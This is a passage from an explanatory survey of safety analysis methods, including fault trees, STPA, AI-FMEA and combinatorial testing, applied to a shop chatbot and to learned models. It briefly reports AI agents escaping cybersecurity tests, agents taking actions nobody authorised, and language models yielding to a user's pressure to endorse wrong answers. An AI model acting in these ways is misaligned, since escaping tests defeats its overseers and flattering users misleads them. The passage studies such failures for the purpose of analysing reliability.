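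This figure is accurate only if the tree includes every event that can cause a wrong answer. If the policy page itself contains an error in 1 case in 10,000, both checks will approve the wrong answer, because they compare the draft with that page. The tree omits this event, which would cause about fifty times as many wrong answers as the tree predicts, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the omission.

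Organisations don't always welcome numerical estimates of risk. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that it discouraged the agency from quantifying risk. NASA relied on failure mode and effects analysis and other qualitative methods until the Challenger accident of 1986, after which its use of fault trees began to grow.

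### Two safeguards with a shared weakness

The calculation also assumed that the two checks fail independently, so that they jointly miss 1% × 1% of wrong drafts, or 1 in 10,000. If both checks read the same ambiguous policy wording, they will sometimes miss the same drafts. Engineers often handle such common-cause failures with the *beta-factor model*, in which a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a shared cause that defeats both components at once. If β is a tenth, the joint rate has two parts:

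- Shared cause: 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%
- Separate misses that happen to coincide: (0.9 × 1%)² = 0.0081%

The total is 0.1081%, or about 1 in 925. The shared cause accounts for a tenth of each check's misses but 93% of the cases both miss. It makes the checks miss together almost eleven times as often as they would if their misses were independent.

A third check with the same weakness would hardly help. Three independent checks would together miss one wrong draft in a million, but with the shared cause, adding the third only lowers the joint miss rate from 1 in 925 to 1 in 999. Halving each check's separate misses would help no more, lowering the original pair's joint rate from 0.108% to 0.102%. Halving the shared misses would lower it to 0.058%.

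Fault trees can represent dependence, because an engineer can add the shared cause as a separate event, but β is hard to estimate. If β is a tenth and the shop tests both checks on 1,000 wrong drafts, it should expect about one joint miss and has a one-in-three chance of seeing none. Without joint tests, the shop knows only that each check misses 1% of wrong drafts, so the joint rate could be anywhere from zero, if the checks never miss the same draft, to 1%, if they always do. Pan and colleagues therefore want evidence of independence, which researchers can look for by running the components on the same cases.

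### Contracts between components

Engineers can also write contracts of the kind introduced earlier, known as *assume-guarantee contracts*. Suppose the chatbot's two main components have these:

- Retriever: if the shop has rebuilt the index in the past day, every passage is at most a day old.
- Language model: if every passage is at most a day old and the session has fewer than twenty messages, the answer agrees with the passages.

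The retriever's guarantee satisfies the model's first assumption, so the engineer can combine the contracts without examining how the retriever and the model interact. No component guarantees the limit on session length, so it becomes an assumption of the whole system that the shop has to enforce. A contract that stated the order of day and month would also expose the mismatched date formats described earlier. The reasoning is harder when components rely on each other's guarantees, because the engineer must then show that none of them can be the first to fail.

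Contracts can tolerate some unreliability. If the retriever and the model each break their guarantees in at most 1% of cases, both guarantees hold at least 98% of the time, however the failures are related. Not knowing that relationship matters little here, because if each fails exactly 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is between 1% and 2%. It mattered far more for the two checks, which could fail together anywhere from 0% to 1% of the time. Modular analysis is therefore much better justified for a chain of components that must all work than for backups that must not fail together.

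These sums need a failure rate that holds wherever the contract's assumptions hold, and a learned component rarely has one. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that engineers traditionally write a functional specification for each component, while a learned component's specification is its training data. Nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, so this specification is always incomplete. Safety then depends on assuming smoothness, roughly that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. The report mentions a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. Its training examples were correct but did not determine which feature it would learn.

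The assumptions in a contract are also hard to monitor. Ideally, a detector would register when a system leaves the conditions it was designed for, and the system would stop. The National Academies point out that a learned detector will make errors too. Counting the chatbot's messages is easy, but no simple program can determine whether a question resembles those in the tests.

One way around the problem is to put an ordinary program after the learned component and write the contract for that program. If the chatbot can issue refunds, a few lines of code can block any refund above £50, whatever the model writes. This works for actions with exact limits. Checking whether a paragraph of advice agrees with a policy requires interpreting what the paragraph means, and a program that could do that reliably would probably need a learned component of its own.

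### Accidents in which nothing fails

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however carefully engineers treat their parts, and that two properties make this likely. The first is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts affect each other in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. The second is *tight coupling*, which means that one event follows another quickly and with little slack, leaving no time to intervene. A system can have one property without the other, as with a university, which is complex but loosely coupled because a problem in one department can wait, or a dam, which is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow judged that nuclear power plants have both properties, and he warned that extra safety devices can add to the complexity.

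The shop's chatbot is more tightly coupled if it can issue refunds itself than if an employee must approve them. Perrow's categories help analysts notice such differences, but he placed systems in them by judgement, so two analysts may disagree about the same system. He also thought that accidents from unexpected interactions were rare compared with accidents from component failures. His argument is compatible with most failures having one simple cause and a few disasters arising from interactions.

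Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, illustrates this with a spacecraft landing on legs. The legs vibrate as they unfold, which sends the computer a signal that the craft has touched down. The computer turns off the thruster, as it should on the ground, but the craft is still in the air and crashes.

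An engineer could reply that the touchdown sensor failed, or that the software failed because it trusted a brief signal. As with the maintenance assistant described earlier, whether a part failed depends on what it was supposed to do. If the sensor's specification covered vibration, or the software's covered false signals, then that part failed. If neither did, the mistake is in the requirements, and testing each part against its specification would not find it. An analyst could also include "false touchdown signal while the legs unfold" in a fault tree. Leveson's claim is therefore best read as being about which events analysts are likely to think of, since the older methods direct their attention to broken parts.

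Her own method, *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out STPA's four steps, which an analyst could apply to the chatbot as follows.

1. *Define the purpose of the analysis.* The loss is that a customer spends money on the strength of wrong advice. The hazard is that the chatbot states a policy that is no longer in force. The analyst also draws the system's boundary, here including the staff who edit the policies.
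2. *Model the control structure.* This is a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back. The policy team orders rebuilds of the index, and a dashboard shows the team when the last one finished.
3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* For each command, the analyst considers what happens if it is missing, if it is wrong, if it comes too early or too late, and if it stops too soon or lasts too long. One unsafe action is to rebuild the index just before an editor saves a new policy.
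4. *Identify loss scenarios.* The analyst looks for reasons why someone might take that action. The team might see today's date on the dashboard and believe that the index includes the new policy.

In this scenario the retriever, the model, the index and the dashboard all work as specified, and the customer still gets the old policy. An FMEA could include this outcome as a failure of the rebuild, but an analyst who considers only whether the rebuild runs would have no reason to ask when it runs. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems among the causes that STPA can help analysts anticipate.

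DNV also regards poor requirements as one of the most common causes of unsafe behaviour. It says in its essay that the effect of a component failure depends on the state of the system and its environment, so an analyst would have to consider each failure in every state. This difficulty applies to any method that covers the same system, including the multi-level modelling that DNV recommends. The essay gives no data to support the claim that such modelling provides better assurance, and DNV concedes that analysts using it may still miss hazards.

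### Weak links between parts

Long before Perrow and Leveson raised these objections, Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gave a reason for optimism about analysing systems part by part. Simon observed that many complex systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that interactions within each part are strong, while those between parts are weak but not zero. His example was a building whose outside walls insulate it perfectly, whose rooms have good but imperfect insulation, and whose cubicles have thin partitions. If the temperature starts out uneven, it soon becomes uniform within each room, while large differences remain between rooms. An engineer studying how one room's temperature changes over the next hour can ignore the other rooms. Over several days the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures.

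Designers can weaken the links between parts further. The shop can start a new session after twenty messages, so that early mistakes do not carry over, or give the chatbot permission to read orders but not to change them. It can also hold refunds in a queue for an employee, which reduces what Perrow called tight coupling. Each change removes some ways for a fault in one part to affect another, but makes the system somewhat less convenient.

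Some links between parts are weak enough to ignore, and others are simple enough to model. Pan and colleagues summarise a simulation in which another team injected errors into a self-driving car's object detection and its estimate of the car's position. The team modelled each module's error rate as its own baseline plus an extra amount triggered by errors in the other modules. This model described the results better than one that treated the modules as independent. The team still analysed the system module by module, adding a term for each link.

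Near-decomposability is less reassuring about rare failures. Simon was describing how systems usually behave, and parts that barely affect each other on most days may do so much more under one unusual condition. A link that carries very little information can also have a large effect. In the lander, a single signal from the leg sensor to the computer was enough to destroy the craft.

Language models make it harder to keep links weak. The retrieved passages, the customer's messages and the shop's instructions all reach the model as text in one context, so any of them may change how the model treats the others. The shop can control what enters the context much more easily than how the model uses it. Simon noted that if complex systems without this kind of structure exist, people may largely fail to observe or understand them. Part-by-part analysis may therefore work on many of the systems we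 know partly because those are the ones we have managed to understand.

### Applying the methods to the same system

Several studies have compared what analysts find using STPA with what they find using the older methods. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran an experiment with 21 students in three groups of seven, who analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each group used a different method on each system, and no two groups used the same method on the same system. The students had two hours per task to list safety requirements for the software.

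| Method | Average share of all requirements listed | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

The paper calls the first column "recall", which normally means the share of real hazards that a method finds. Here it means the share of all the requirements that the students listed using the three methods. The averages add up to 100%, which suggests that a requirement was counted once for each method that produced it. The method with the longest list therefore scores highest, whether or not its extra entries matter. STPA also took longer, and it yielded only about a tenth more requirements per minute than FMEA. Each group agreed on one list per task, so the comparison is based on nine lists by people with little experience of safety analysis.

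Sulaman and colleagues found much less difference when they used FMEA and STPA on the same collision avoidance system for cars, which warns the driver and then brakes automatically. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Both found 13 of these, so 8 were unique to FMEA and 9 to STPA. The analyses took roughly the same time, and both found many software hazards, which advocates of STPA had claimed older methods cannot find. The paper states that FMEA found no hazards involving interactions between components, but some of the 13 shared hazards it reports are of this kind, so the statement can only apply to the 8 that FMEA alone found.

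In the comparison, a researcher with about five years' experience used STPA, and a colleague with 20 years in industry used FMEA without seeing the first list. Because each method had only one analyst, differences between the lists could come from the analysts rather than the methods. If the two analyses were independent and every hazard were equally easy to find, the 13 hazards on both lists would imply a total of about 36 (21 × 22 / 13), of which both analysts missed five or six. Both probably found the obvious hazards, though, which would make the true total higher.

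Two other comparisons favour STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe one from 2014 in which Leveson and colleagues analysed an aircraft's wheel brakes. Using STPA, they identified hazards that the aviation industry's recommended process had omitted, especially those involving software, human factors and operations. Leveson developed STPA, so an independent repetition would carry more weight. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis for systems made up of several interacting, software-intensive systems.

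None of these lists shows that a method prevents accidents. Their length depends partly on how finely an analyst divides the hazards. For example, Sulaman and colleagues matched two of STPA's broader hazards to two FMEA hazards each. Some entries hardly matter, such as the three STPA hazards they rated negligible. An entry also prevents an accident only if a team acts on it and the remedy works. A better test would be to give analysts the design of an older system without its history, then compare their lists with the accidents it later had. Even this would show only that the analysts could have foreseen those accidents.

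STPA's results also depend on who uses it. Thomas's 2025 proposal for a more formal fourth step is meant to help new practitioners who get stuck and to help reviewers find gaps in the scenarios. A complete list of events is as hard to guarantee with STPA as with a fault tree, although STPA gives the analyst different prompts.

### Adapting the older methods to AI

The National Academies still treat FMEA as one of the basic tools for safety-critical systems, and they propose adapting the engineering process for learned components instead of abandoning it. Engineers would first divide the conditions of use into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing in rain. They would then set an accuracy target for each component in each scenario and collect enough data to meet it. This makes some combinations of conditions explicit and prevents good performance in common scenarios from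 hiding poor performance in rare ones. A separate team would collect its own data for verification.

The proposal keeps the analysis largely modular, but the National Academies find that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods discount rare events. Each component would also need a detector for unfamiliar inputs. Engineers cannot fully check such a detector before deployment because they can only test it on kinds of novelty they have already thought of.

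Pan and colleagues take the adaptation further in their AI version of failure mode analysis, AI-FMEA, published in September 2026. It places failures at four levels:

- *Technical components*, such as a model that gives a wrong prediction.
- *The operational loop*, in which an agent may choose the wrong tool or trust stale memory although each of its outputs looks plausible.
- *The agent's conduct*, including actions that nobody authorised.
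- *Networks and governance*, for instance when agents lose information as they pass work to each other.

For each failure mode, the analyst records the likely causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that might prevent it. When several agents summarise a document in turn, for example, the signal is that critical facts disappear between one agent and the next, and one control is to pass on extracts from the original. An AI-FMEA can thus have rows for links between components as well as for the components themselves, which answers part of Leveson's criticism. Pan and colleagues also accept that a severe incident may involve all four levels at once, as they think some recent escapes from cybersecurity tests did. But a table with one row per failure mode does not show which failures are dangerous in combination.

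The AI-FMEA paper proposes the method but does not test whether teams that use it find more hazards or have fewer failures. It argues that reliability researchers now need better records more than another taxonomy, especially field data that relate each failure to how much the system was used and under what conditions.

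## Failure records in ordinary software: how many conditions a failure needs

Ordinary software has decades of failure records. In 1999, researchers at NIST began using them to measure interaction order, the number of conditions that must occur together to trigger a failure. They read reports of recalls and bugs and counted the conditions behind each failure.

Medical device recalls illustrate how the conditions for a failure are counted. *Advanced Combinatorial Test Methods for System Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) describes a failure with one condition, in which users could set a carbon dioxide alarm above its upper limit without any warning. Another failure needed two conditions. A ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. The recalled failure with the most conditions needed four. According to *Combinatorial Software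 Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009), the error appeared when a pump had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged.

### The records

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide for software testers, collects the results. Each percentage below is the share of failures that needed at most the given number of conditions.

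| Records | Reports | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device recalls | 109 | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 194 | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web server | 171 | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA database | 329 | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The medical recalls come from 15 years of US Food and Drug Administration data on devices already in use. Kuhn and Reilly took the browser and server bugs from the public databases of Mozilla and Apache for *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (2002), when both programs were still under development. For their 2004 paper, Kuhn and colleagues analysed error reports from development and integration tests of the NASA system, which gathers and stores scientific data.

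No failure in these records needed more than six conditions. Most failures need one or two conditions and progressively fewer need three or more, a pattern NIST calls the *interaction rule*. The proportions vary a lot. In a doctoral study of network security software that the guide cites, 62% of failures needed one or two conditions (17% needed just one), and none needed more than five. *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems* (2016) reports a similar pattern for 135 configuration faults in 24 programs. One or two options were enough for 83% of the faults, and under 5% involved more than four.

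The medical devices were already in use, yet they had a higher share of failures that needed only one or two conditions than any of the programs still under development. We might expect a lower share in products in use, because testing should already have removed the simple faults and left only failures that need rare combinations. The network software fits this expectation.

Bugs that needed only a few conditions to trigger did not always share those conditions. Kuhn and Reilly found that almost every condition in the browser reports was unique to one bug, so most of these bugs were simple but had little in common. In the server reports, it was not unusual for the same condition to appear in several bugs. The studies also counted each bug once, however many users it affected, so the percentages don't show which failures users met most often.

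### How far to trust the counts

Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count conditions, and 106 of those needed one or two. In the worst case, where all the other 233 recalls needed three or more, the share needing one or two would be 31% instead of 97%. Even short of that, the failures that could be counted may well be simpler than the rest, because complicated failures are probably harder to diagnose and write up. The browser study was filtered in a similar way, because Kuhn and Reilly used only critical bugs that developers had verified and fixed, which would exclude bugs that nobody could reproduce. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type*, suggest that "Mandelbugs", which seem to come and go at random, need more conditions than other bugs.

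The maximum of six is based on very few cases. About one browser bug needed six conditions. The server's share was 3.6%, but the server percentages don't fit a total of 171 bugs. They would fit a total of 168 or 84, which would mean that six or three server bugs needed six conditions. Kuhn and Reilly presumably excluded reports they could not classify. Even these counts may be too high, because server reports often listed a whole set of configuration settings, including irrelevant ones. Other counts may be too low, because a function that triggers a bug counts as one condition even if it sets several.

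The count also depends on how someone describes the failure. In their 2004 paper, Kuhn and colleagues attributed the Mars Pathfinder failure to "a complex series of events". The 2010 overview that describes the ventilator lists two conditions for the same failure: the craft was collecting a particular type of data, and medium-priority tasks exceeded a certain load. For the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, the 2004 paper counts one condition, a higher horizontal velocity than that of Ariane 4. This count includes only the trigger, and an accident investigator would also ask why the software contained a number conversion that could fail at that speed.

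### Covering arrays

To test every *t*-way combination with few tests, testers use a *covering array*, a table in which each row is a test and each column is a parameter. Whichever *t* columns we choose, every combination of their values appears in at least one row. For three on-off switches and *t* = 2, four tests are enough:

| Test | Switch A | Switch B | Switch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
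| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two switches go through all four of their joint settings. The tests would miss a failure that needs all three switches on.

The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of switches. A device with 34 switches has 2³⁴ settings, or about 17 billion, but according to the 2010 guide, 33 tests cover every three-way combination. There are 5,984 ways to choose three switches and eight settings for each choice, which makes 47,872 combinations, and each test covers 5,984 of them. Adding switches requires few extra tests, because the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Raising *t* by one requires many more, because it multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of values per parameter.

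NIST calls this kind of testing "effectively exhaustive" but warns that it isn't guaranteed to find every defect. Testers must group the values of continuous parameters into ranges and assume that the program treats all values in a range alike. They must also be able to recognise a wrong output.

Less obviously, *t* must count every condition, including those that only allow the program to reach the faulty code. The guide gives an example with five switches in which the faulty code misbehaves when *c* and *d* are both on, but the program reaches that code only if *a* or *b* is off. The failure seems to need two conditions, but a three-way array is needed to be certain of exposing it. *GenTree* (2021), a study of configurable programs, describes many such "enabling" options. For example, a program's help option must be off, because otherwise the program prints a message and exits. Few people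 would mention in a bug report that help was off, so a tester who takes *t* from bug reports may set it too low.

The 2009 article offers some evidence that the method helps in practice. It describes ten commercial projects in which one team chose tests in its usual way and another used a tool that covers all pairs. The second group found 2.4 times as many defects per hour and 13% more overall. Justin Hunter, who ran the comparison, founded a company that sells such a tool. The comparison also can't measure how many defects both teams missed.

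### Train-control programs

Ahmed, Enoiu and colleagues (2020) got a much less encouraging result in *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing*. They generated tests for 37 train-control programs from Bombardier Transportation, which had ten inputs each on average. They then made 1,368 faulty versions of the programs, each with one small change, such as an AND replaced by an XOR, and checked whether the tests made each version give a different output from the original. Two-way tests detected 52% of the faults on average, three-way tests 57% and four-way tests about 60%. If the interaction rule held here, four-way tests should have detected nearly all the faults.

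Ahmed and colleagues suggest that faults may involve more interaction than researchers had thought. However, going from two-way to four-way tests took about five times as many tests and gained less than ten points, which suggests that something else was also limiting them. (The differences were not statistically significant, but the team used a test meant for separate samples. All three sets of tests ran on the same 37 programs, so a paired comparison would have been more sensitive.)

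One likely limit is timing. The programs run in a loop and contain timers, so a fault may show only if an input stays on for several seconds, and a combination of input values doesn't specify how long each one lasts. Tests can also miss a fault because of the values chosen. If a fault changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", the two versions differ only when the compared values are equal. This failure may need just one condition, but no covering array will reveal it unless the tester picks a value that makes them equal. The tests also left 12% to 16% of the programs' branches uncovered. Some altered programs may have behaved exactly like the original, and Ahmed and colleagues counted these as missed faults because they could not identify them.

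Injected faults may also differ from natural ones. A tool inserts them wherever its rules allow, while a bug database contains only mistakes that programmers made and somebody noticed. Only one of the six studies listed in NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* used injected faults, in a module of an aircraft collision avoidance system. Two conditions were enough for 53% of those faults, which is almost the same as the train result and the lowest share of the six. Four conditions were enough for 89%, and five for all of them. The low shares for two conditions may mean that natural records understate how many conditions failures need, because simple failures are easier to notice. They may also mean that tools insert faults that programmers rarely make.

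### From ordinary programs to learned models

A deployed AI system contains a good deal of ordinary software. The shop's chatbot needs code to rebuild the index, look up orders and enforce the refund limit, and much of that code depends on settings with only a few values. The interaction rule probably applies to this code about as well as it does to other programs.

It is less likely to apply to the model itself, because of where the rule seems to come from. The 2010 guide counts the variables in 7,685 branching statements from aircraft software. In 74% of them there is one variable, and in 94% there are one or two. Kacker and Kuhn (2016), in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, show that a model built on the distribution of branch conditions and on the combinations already seen in testing closely reproduces the recorded faults. On this account, failures need few conditions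 because programmers write decisions that depend on few variables. (Nineteen of the statements had seven or more, so six is not a hard limit even in ordinary code.)

Nobody writes a neural network's decisions this way. According to NIST, a network's behaviour depends on connections formed from large volumes of input, and testing such systems is an unsolved problem. In slides on autonomous systems, NIST asks whether their failures also involve one to six factors. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing neural networks under combined disturbances, likewise describes combinatorial testing as assuming that failures involve only a few interacting factors.

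The closest case to AI in the early NIST papers is the Remote Agent, an expert system that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Kuhn and Reilly report that tests covering all pairs of inputs found 88% of its correctness and convergence bugs but only 50% of its engine interface bugs. So even within one system, testing all pairs can work much better for some parts than for others.

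The most serious limit for a model that classifies images or text is probably that nobody has a list of the right parameters. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) explains that researchers extending the method to machine learning treat the model's input features as the parameters. This is reasonable for a table of loan applications with columns for age and income, but harder for images. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, mention an accident in which a camera failed to recognise a white truck. A person can identify "white" and "truck" as conditions, but a network receives pixel values, and its errors may depend on patterns that have no name.

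Kuhn and Reilly could not classify some server bugs with much certainty because users had reported only a web page that triggered the bug, not what about the page caused it. Transcripts of failed chatbot conversations often have the same limitation, since they show the conversation that led to the failure but not which parts of it were responsible.

Grouping values into ranges is also harder to justify for a learned model. In ordinary code, an engineer can check whether all positive account balances follow the same path, but a learned model has no such path to check. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) cites critics who argue that dividing a network's inputs into discrete values creates a space with few natural inputs and many adversarial ones (inputs designed to cause errors). The critics also claimed that coverage is unrelated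 to error on natural inputs, but the paper presents evidence from handwritten digits against this claim. A correlation between coverage and error can make coverage useful, but it doesn't show that failures need only a few conditions.

A language model's randomness also makes the conditions harder to count. The shop's chatbot fails in a quarter of conversations with both a stale index and a long session, and it sometimes fails when neither is present. Neither condition is necessary, and the two together are not sufficient, so the failures have no exact number of triggering conditions. A single test of the combination would miss the problem three times out of four, and it takes 11 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

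Order hardly matters for a model that classifies each image separately, but it may be the most important limit for an AI agent. NIST's guide includes covering arrays for sequences of events, which suit a device with a known list of events. But an agent's next step can be almost any text or action, and a mistake at step 3 may affect what it does at step 30.

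## Experiments that combine disturbances to an AI model's input

Experimenters can disturb a trained model's input in several ways at once and count the errors. Because they choose which disturbances to combine, they can measure failure rates even for combinations that would rarely appear in a shop's logs. The results show whether the effect of several disturbances together can be predicted from the effects of single disturbances or pairs.

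### Predicting three disturbances from two

*TestifAI* reports an experiment of this kind on five models. Four of them work with images (handwritten digits, small photographs, road scenes and traffic signs), and the fifth judges whether two questions mean the same thing. For each task, the team chose three disturbances, such as brightness, zoom and motion blur for the digits, or synonyms, typos and contractions for the questions. Each disturbance has six levels, from 0 (absent) to 5, which makes 6³ = 216 combinations:

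- 1 with no disturbance
- 15 with one
- 75 with two
- 125 with all three

Each test applies one combination of disturbances to the whole dataset and records the share of examples the model still gets right. The team ran all 216 tests for each task but used only the 91 with at most two disturbances to train a *random forest*, a prediction method that averages many decision trees. They then compared the forest's predictions with the measured accuracies.

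Over 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy, but this figure covers all 216 combinations, including the 91 that the forest was trained on. If all the larger errors fell among the 125 new combinations, about 17% of the predictions for those combinations could be off by more than 10 points. The paper also reports an error of less than 7% for accuracy averaged over many combinations, where errors in opposite directions partly cancel. In the harshest region, where all three disturbances are at level 3 or above and every combination is new to the forest, the largest error for any task was 10.9 points.

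The main benefit is less computation, since skipping the three-way tests removes 58% of the model runs. For the four image tasks, the team also stopped each test once its accuracy had settled, which raised the saving to between 62% and 83%. With four disturbances, 171 of the 1,296 combinations have at most two disturbances, and forests trained on those 171 did about as well as in the three-disturbance case. Single disturbances and pairs also made a better training set than the same number of tests drawn at random from all the combinations.

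### Why pairs are not the same as independence

The simplest way to predict a model's accuracy under combined disturbances is to assume that the disturbances act independently. In the team's example, a model is right 90% of the time under the first disturbance, 80% under the second and 70% under the third. Its accuracy should then be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 under the first two and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under all three. To check this assumption, the team proposes comparing the accuracy measured for each of the 75 pairs with the product of the two individual accuracies, using a chi-squared test to judge whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

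Independence here means that each disturbance multiplies accuracy by the same factor whether or not the others are present. Adding the losses of 10, 20 and 30 points would instead predict an accuracy of 0.4. The product rule also needs a correction for models that make mistakes on undisturbed inputs. The road-scene model is right only 82.2% of the time on undisturbed images. Three harmless disturbances would leave it at 82.2%, but the product rule predicts 0.822³, or about 56%, so the test could report an interaction where there is none. Dividing each accuracy by the undisturbed accuracy before multiplying would solve this.

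Predicting from pairs requires a weaker assumption than predicting from single disturbances. Suppose the second and third disturbances together reduce accuracy to 0.40 instead of the expected 0.56. The product of the three separate accuracies is still 0.504, which is now too high. If the first disturbance interacts with neither of the others, and combining all three adds no further interaction, the prediction from pairs is 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36. Accurate predictions from pairs therefore suggest only that interactions among three disturbances are small, since any two may still interact strongly.

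The forest uses neither formula. Every combination in its training data leaves out at least one disturbance. If each tree keeps splitting until it has separated all the tested combinations, which is the default in the software the team used, it must give a new three-way combination the accuracy measured for one of the pairs within it. For example, it might give brightness 2, zoom 4 and blur 2 the accuracy measured for brightness 2 and zoom 4 with no blur. In the independent example, such a forest would predict between 0.56 and 0.72, when the correct value is 0.504. The forest's small errors may therefore mean that a third disturbance usually did little extra harm, not that the forest had learned how disturbances combine. The evaluation does not compare the forest with plain multiplication, which might have done better.

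The team chose the forest's settings by their error on a held-out set of three-way results, so its predictions were not entirely independent of the data it was meant to predict. The five models are also small classifiers by current standards. The experiment measures average accuracy, which barely reflects rare failures. A combination that makes a model misread one traffic sign in a thousand lowers its accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the forest's typical error.

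Some of the heavily disturbed inputs may also be unfair tests. The paper shows two versions of one image with the same total level of disturbance, only one of which appears to be a plausible photograph, based on an image-quality score. A model's error on the other version may give an engineer no information about how the model will perform on the road. *TestifAI* acknowledges that its method can misjudge models whose behaviour under three disturbances can't be predicted from their behaviour under pairs, and recommends adding some tests that combine three disturbances when engineers suspect this.

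### Changing a language model's prompt

Language models often give different answers when a question is presented differently but its meaning stays the same. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) made seven kinds of change to multiple-choice questions and tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Three of their six datasets contain questions with correct answers, and the other three ask for opinions or values. They measured consistency as the share of a question's versions that received the model's most common answer.

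Average consistency was 94% when the researchers replaced words with near-synonyms, 91% when they paraphrased the instructions, 80% when they changed the labels on the options and 41% when they changed the order of the options. Within their categories, instability was therefore largely concentrated in one kind of change.

The effect of each kind of change also varied with the model and the dataset, and both interactions were highly significant. Reordering the options reduced consistency to 49% for factual questions and 33% for questions about opinions, while near-synonyms affected the two types almost equally. So an engineer who finds that one model tolerates rewording on one task can't assume the same of another model or task. Kamal and colleagues tested each kind of change separately, so their results don't show whether reordering the options does more harm when the question also contains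 typos.

In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) combined changes to the prompt to test whether pressure from a user makes a model less accurate or leads it to endorse a wrong answer that the user has suggested. Each prompt began with a standing instruction to put either accuracy or the user's satisfaction first. The user's message then contained none, some or all of four kinds of pressure: demands for obedience, insults, approval that depends on compliance, and insistence on the user's version of the facts. This gives 2 × 2⁴ = 32 prompts for each question. The researchers tested six models on about 30,000 questions in English and Chinese.

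They analysed the results with logistic regression, so "no interaction" means that the effects multiply the odds. In three open Qwen3 models, none of the interactions between the standing instruction and a kind of pressure was statistically significant for yielding to the wrong answer. An and colleagues describe these models as near-additive on this outcome. For accuracy, however, 7 of the same models' 12 interactions were significant. In the smallest, Qwen3-8B, insistence on the user's version of the facts cut the odds of a correct answer by about 58% under the accuracy instruction and 84% under the satisfaction instruction. Two outcomes from one experiment can thus give opposite impressions of whether the causes are separable. (Some of the non-significant estimates for yielding were also as large as significant ones for accuracy, so noise may have hidden some interactions.)

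Gemini 2.5 Pro had clearer interactions. In the regression estimates, insistence on the user's version of the facts multiplied the odds of yielding by about 3.6 under the accuracy instruction but reduced them by more than half under the satisfaction instruction. Measuring the effect on a different scale would not remove this interaction, because the effect reverses direction.

The experiment covered every combination of the five factors, enough to estimate 32 coefficients, but the regression has only 10. It leaves out every term that involves two or more kinds of pressure, so it cannot show whether insults and demands for obedience are worse together than their separate effects would suggest. The additivity that An and colleagues report in the open models is therefore only between the standing instruction and each kind of pressure.

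### How many words an output depends on

Other researchers treat each word in a prompt as a factor that can be present or masked. Let *v*(*T*) be the model's score for the correct answer, measured in log-odds, when it sees only the words in the set *T*. The interaction among the words in a set *S* is then

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

with the sum running over every set *T* within *S*, including *S* itself and the empty set. For two words, this is the interaction measure already used for the chatbot's two conditions. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, give the example of "green hand", an expression for a beginner. Neither word has this meaning alone, so an interaction between them has to supply it.

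The interactions and the score with every word masked always add up to exactly the model's score. This follows from the formula and would be true of any function, so it isn't evidence about language models. Most interactions are also close to zero, and that is evidence about the models. Qin and colleagues reproduced the scores with little error using only the largest 3% to 5% of interactions. That can still be hundreds of interactions. One of their examples has 13 words in the question and options, and their method calculates 16,384 interactions for an input of that length, so 3% is nearly 500.

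They then tested 50 open models with prompt templates that differed only in details such as capitalization and separators. When such a change altered the model's answer, about half of the larger interactions reversed direction, and fewer than 7% kept roughly the same size and direction. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Interactions among many words changed more than those among few.

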